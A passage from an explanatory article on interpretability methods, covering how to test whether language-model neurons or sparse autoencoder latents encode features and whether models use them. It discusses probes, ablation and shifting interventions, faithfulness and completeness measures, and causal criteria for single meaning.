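The autoencoder may have kept the information despite the missing latent, since its reconstructions preserved 99.4% of the variance in the activations. Direction error may also be hard to capture in a single latent, because it plausibly depends on several properties of an event. A separate output module trained to predict the error relied on latents related to brightness and signal quality. In that case, the label would resemble "athlete" in the earlier example, with the information divided among several units.

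A researcher can check for this by training a probe on all the latents together. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* found large gaps between probes and single latents in a protein model, and ran this check. In the model's main part, the probe on all latents reached about 97% of the F1 of a probe on the raw activations, so the concepts were present but spread over several latents. In the part that generates the protein's structure, the figure was only about 82%, which suggests that the autoencoder there had lost some of the information or stored it in a less linear form.

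A latent can also be missing from one layer but present in another, so testing only one layer might wrongly suggest that the model lacks the feature. In PolarBERT's final layer, no latent for an event's depth in the detector passed the tests, but one in layer 2 reached an AUC of 0.986, and 0.984 after matching.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean that the model uses a latent. The strongest latent in the final layer fires on bright events with little noise and has an AUC of 0.91. Setting it to zero increased the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, barely more than the 0.024° for unrelated latents that fire about as often.

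## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

The PolarBERT latent for bright events had an AUC of 0.91, but setting it to zero hardly changed the model's output. A neuron can also score well without affecting the output, because the scores described so far depend only on its activations. If a researcher set the output weights of a perfect French neuron to zero, its activation on each input would not change, and neither would its F1 or its correlation with the probe, but the neuron could no longer affect anything later in the model. Agreement with a probe therefore shows that the neuron carries information about the feature, but the researcher has to intervene on the neuron to find out whether the model uses that information.

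### Three ways to change a neuron

Suppose a neuron averages 5 on French tokens and 4 on all others, and 1% of tokens are French. The three common interventions change it by different amounts:

| Intervention | Average value on French tokens afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 0 | −5 |
| Set it to its average over all text | 4.01 | −0.99 |
| Shift it by the difference between the classes | 4 | −1 |

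Zeroing the neuron is the weakest test. In this example, it moves the neuron's activation five times as far as the feature does, possibly to a value that never occurs in ordinary text. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the French signal or only the unfamiliar activation. Arora and colleagues mention this risk and use averages in their main experiments. Zeroing is more reasonable for a neuron that stays near zero unless the feature is present.

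Setting the neuron to its average activation removes the distinction between French and other text but keeps the neuron at a normal level. The result depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If half of the dataset's tokens were French, the average would be 4.5, and the neuron's activation on French tokens would change only half as much.

Shifting is the strongest test because its predicted effect is specific. Subtracting 1 on French tokens should make the model's output less French, and adding 1 on English tokens should make it more French. A change in the predicted direction is much better evidence than a general loss of accuracy.

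A researcher needs to compare these effects with the same kind of change elsewhere in the layer. One formula covers all the cases:

a′ = a + (t − v·a)v

Here v is a unit vector, and t is the activation vector's new component along v. If v is the neuron's axis, the formula sets that neuron to t. If v is the probe direction, the formula changes the probe's output. Using the axis of a randomly chosen neuron as v provides a control.

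If changing the activations along the probe direction has a large effect but changing the neuron has a small one, the model seems to use the feature mostly through other neurons. For example, if 16 neurons carry a feature equally and their effects add up, each supplies only a sixteenth of the total effect, even if each detects the feature perfectly. If neither change has an effect, the model may not use the feature for the behaviour being tested.

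The probe's weights form a filter for detecting the feature, so they are not always the right direction for shifting activations. In the earlier example with a French neuron and a formality neuron, the weights are proportional to (1.1, −1). Shifting activations along them to add French would also lower the formality neuron, although French text leaves that neuron unchanged. Shifting along the class-mean difference, (1, 0), would change only the French neuron. Removing the probe direction also leaves some of the French signal behind. A second probe trained on the remaining activations would still be 59% accurate, compared with 50% after removing the class-mean difference.

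The random neurons should fire about as often as the candidate, and the researcher should change their activations by the same amount. Otherwise the candidate could have the largest effect only because the researcher changed it the most.

### Necessary, sufficient or redundant

Removing a neuron tests whether the model needs it. To test whether the neuron is enough, the researcher can keep it and remove everything else, or add its signal to an input without the feature and see whether the behaviour appears. Arora and colleagues use one measure for each question. For a set of neurons C and a measure m of the model's behaviour, they are

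faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with everything except C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

"Intact" means that a neuron keeps its real activation, while the other neurons take their average activations. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it is sufficient on its own, and a completeness of 0, meaning none of the behavior remains without it. Lower completeness is better, so the name is easy to misread.

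The two measures can disagree about a single neuron. Suppose two neurons always fire together when a feature is present, and a later layer combines them in one of three ways:

| What the later layer needs | Faithfulness of neuron 1 | Completeness of neuron 1 | Loss of behaviour when neuron 1 is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron | 1 | 1 | None |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 | All of it |
| The sum of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half |

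In the first row, removing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect because the other replaces it, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Only removing both reveals that the model depends on them. Later layers can hide an effect in a similar way if they recompute the missing information from other parts of the residual stream.

Sparse probes make this problem worse, because a probe that already has neuron 1 gains nothing from adding an exact copy of it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes may miss important neurons for this reason, and recommend repeated pruning, which means taking out the neurons already found and searching again. Removing all the neurons found this way is a fairer test of necessity than removing only the first.

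### Changing the grammar of a word

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether altering neurons in multilingual BERT changes one grammatical property of a word without changing the rest of the word. They altered the representation of every word with that property, such as every verb with a tense, then let the remaining layers predict the word. They worked in English, Spanish and French, again treating the entries of a layer's output as neurons.

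They counted only the predictions that had the right lemma but the wrong value for the feature being changed, because any damage to the representation will produce some wrong predictions. The lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "makes" and "made" share the lemma "make". If the intervention is on tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not.

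Zeroing neurons gave almost no information about tense, number or gender. In most of the experiments, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and after 600–700 neurons were zeroed it mostly predicted punctuation. Zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking sometimes gave better results than zeroing them from the top.

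Their second method shifts each selected neuron towards its average for another value of the property:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

The factor α is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest class-mean difference made the model get 49% of the words wrong, and 37% of all its predictions had the right lemma but the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave an error rate of 1%, with no errors of this kind. Shifting neurons in random order raised the error rate only slightly, and shifting them from the bottom of a ranking upward had no effect. This is good evidence that the top-ranked neurons can control gender in the model's output.

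This intervention is weaker evidence about how the model uses these neurons on ordinary text, because the largest factor was 8, which moved the top neuron by eight times the normal difference between masculine and feminine words. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12, and small values changed few words in the intended way.

The neurons with the most effect came from a different ranking than the one that worked best with small probes. For layer 2, the table gives the share of predictions with the right lemma but the wrong value at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons at that point is in brackets.

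| Property | Linear probe's weights | Gaussian classifier | Class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking gave the best accuracy for small sets of neurons, but it comes last in all three rows. The class-mean difference, usually the weakest of the three in the probing experiments, does best or nearly best with the fewest neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a layer encodes overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same.

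However, the experiment favours ranking neurons by class-mean difference. The size of each shift depends on that same difference, so this ranking picks the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. A fairer comparison would shift every set of neurons by the same total distance. The class-mean ranking also caused more unintended errors, which suggests that it selects neurons the model uses for other properties too. In XLM-R, the linear probe's ranking did about as well as the class-mean ranking.

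### The French neuron in small and large models

Zeroing MLP neurons in generative models can give clearer results. Gurnee and colleagues set individual context neurons in Pythia to zero on every token and measured the increase in the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In both models, the loss on other text barely changed.

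The contrast between French and other text is good evidence that the small model uses its neuron for French. Damage from an unfamiliar activation would be less likely to affect only one language, although a neuron that rarely fires on other text has little effect there anyway.

The 0.2% increase in loss is harder to interpret. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, so several may help to recognise French, and the others could make up for the missing one. Averaging over all tokens could also hide a strong effect on a few. If the whole increase fell on 1% of the tokens, and their loss was average to begin with, it would rise by 20%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons help the model interpret tokens, such as "return", that occur in several contexts. Measuring the loss just after such tokens would therefore be a more sensitive test than averaging over whole passages.

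### Finding neurons by their effect

A researcher can also look for influential neurons first. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their data consisted of pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms.

Removing every neuron in turn would take far too many runs, so they estimated each neuron's effect as

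(activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × (change in the score difference per unit of activation)

The second factor is a gradient, which one backward pass through the model computes for every neuron. The version that worked best treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers during this pass. A neuron gets a high value only if it responds differently to the two sentences and the model's choice of verb depends on that neuron. A follow-up test ran the original model with all but the highest-ranked neurons set to their average values.

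About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect on sentence pairs not used to select the neurons. In these counts, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that small groups of neurons can account for a behaviour in models of this kind. It doesn't identify a single neuron for plural subjects, since each of the 100 may contribute only a little. The test sentences also follow four fixed templates. A neuron with a large effect on the choice between "is" and "are" in these sentences may not detect plural subjects in ordinary text, so its activations still need to be compared with labels.

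Arora and colleagues provide a clearer single-neuron result. They multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. An automatic description links this neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of their 50 questions about state capitals, the scaling could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

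They also changed each of the six groups of neurons in the Dallas example. Changing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their descriptions, but changing the "state" group did not. A meaningful description was therefore not enough to predict whether changing a group would change the top answer. The "state" neurons may still matter, because other neurons could compensate for them, or changing them could shift the probabilities without changing which answer comes first.

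### Neurons that other methods find again

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active units at a time. Researchers often use transcoders because they expect the model's own neurons to be polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they were trained on. They found that many transcoder units are close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically account for about half or more of all unit activations.

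The copies were also the most reproducible part of the transcoders. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starting points, most of the units that appeared in both were copies of neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the copies alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining units scored about 0.05.

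An intervention supports the claim that Llama 3.1 8B uses specific neurons for addition. Earlier research had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder units that match these neurons, and removing the units' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

These findings make neurons more credible as units that models use, but checking for a matching transcoder unit is not a useful test of any particular neuron, because 93% of the neurons in the Gemma layer had at least one match in a wide transcoder. The number of matches also depends on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the transcoder's input directions to those of neurons, the share of transcoder units with an input direction resembling a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%.

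By one measure, transcoder units were much better than neurons at detecting the two-word phrases described earlier. The best transcoder unit activated most strongly on the target phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, while the neurons selected by sparse probing did so for almost none. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these phrases as separate features, since a transcoder can learn a unit that matches nothing in the MLP. Most of their evidence about the model's computation also comes from how the model responds to small changes in the input, rather than from interventions.

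### A causal test for single meaning

If a neuron can detect a feature without affecting the model, detection alone cannot establish what the neuron means to the model. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, published in 2026, develops this argument. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use when they claim that a unit has a single meaning:

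- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Researchers cannot split it into smaller components.

A unit can pass one criterion for having a single meaning and fail another. The paper argues that a unit has a single meaning if and only if it meets two conditions. It must correspond to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

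On this view, a neuron's F1 against a probe measures only the second criterion, reliable detection, so even a perfect score cannot show that the neuron has a single meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats an explanation's success at predicting a unit's activations as relevant evidence but not sufficient proof.

The causal view also changes what counts as a polysemantic neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects behaviour associated with both. For example, one of the Pythia neurons described earlier fires on "prime factors" and on German words beginning with "Schönhe". It is polysemantic under this definition only if changing it affects what the model does in both cases.

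Researchers still have to choose how finely to divide concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the categories are mammals and non-mammals, but two if they are species. Intervening on the neuron separately for each kind of input can make this choice less arbitrary. If removing a basketball neuron lowers the probability of the same basketball words after players' names and team names, splitting its meaning into two concepts adds little, but if the effects differ, the split improves the explanation.

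This argument gives a good reason not to infer a single meaning from a probe's score, but the causal criterion is hard to apply. Researchers can test only some of a model's behaviours, and redundancy can hide a neuron's effect on any of them. Two causal explanations may also predict the same result for every intervention tried so far. A successful intervention therefore supports a claim about the tested behaviour more strongly than a claim about everything the neuron does.

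### Combining agreement with effect

An effect is large if it clearly exceeds the effects of the same change on comparable random neurons. It should also be specific, so that changing a French neuron affects French text much more than other text. With both results, a researcher can place the neuron in one of four groups:

| Agreement with the reference | Effect on the model | Likely interpretation | Next step |
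|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large and specific | The model uses the neuron for the feature or something close to it | Shift the neuron in both directions and test it on new kinds of text |
| High | Small | The model doesn't use the neuron, other neurons replace it, or the test measures the wrong behaviour | Change the probe direction and groups of similar neurons, and measure other outputs |
| Low | Large | The model uses the neuron for another feature, part of this one, or a combination | Sort the neuron's errors and revise the label |
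| Low | Small | The tests give no reason to link the neuron to the feature | Look at other neurons and layers |

The French neuron in the smallest Pythia model belongs in the first row, and the one in the largest model belongs in the second unless a more sensitive test finds a bigger effect. The "short" latent belongs in the third row because it misses most words that start with S but supplies the first letter of "short". A researcher who kept only units that agree with the probe would have discarded it.
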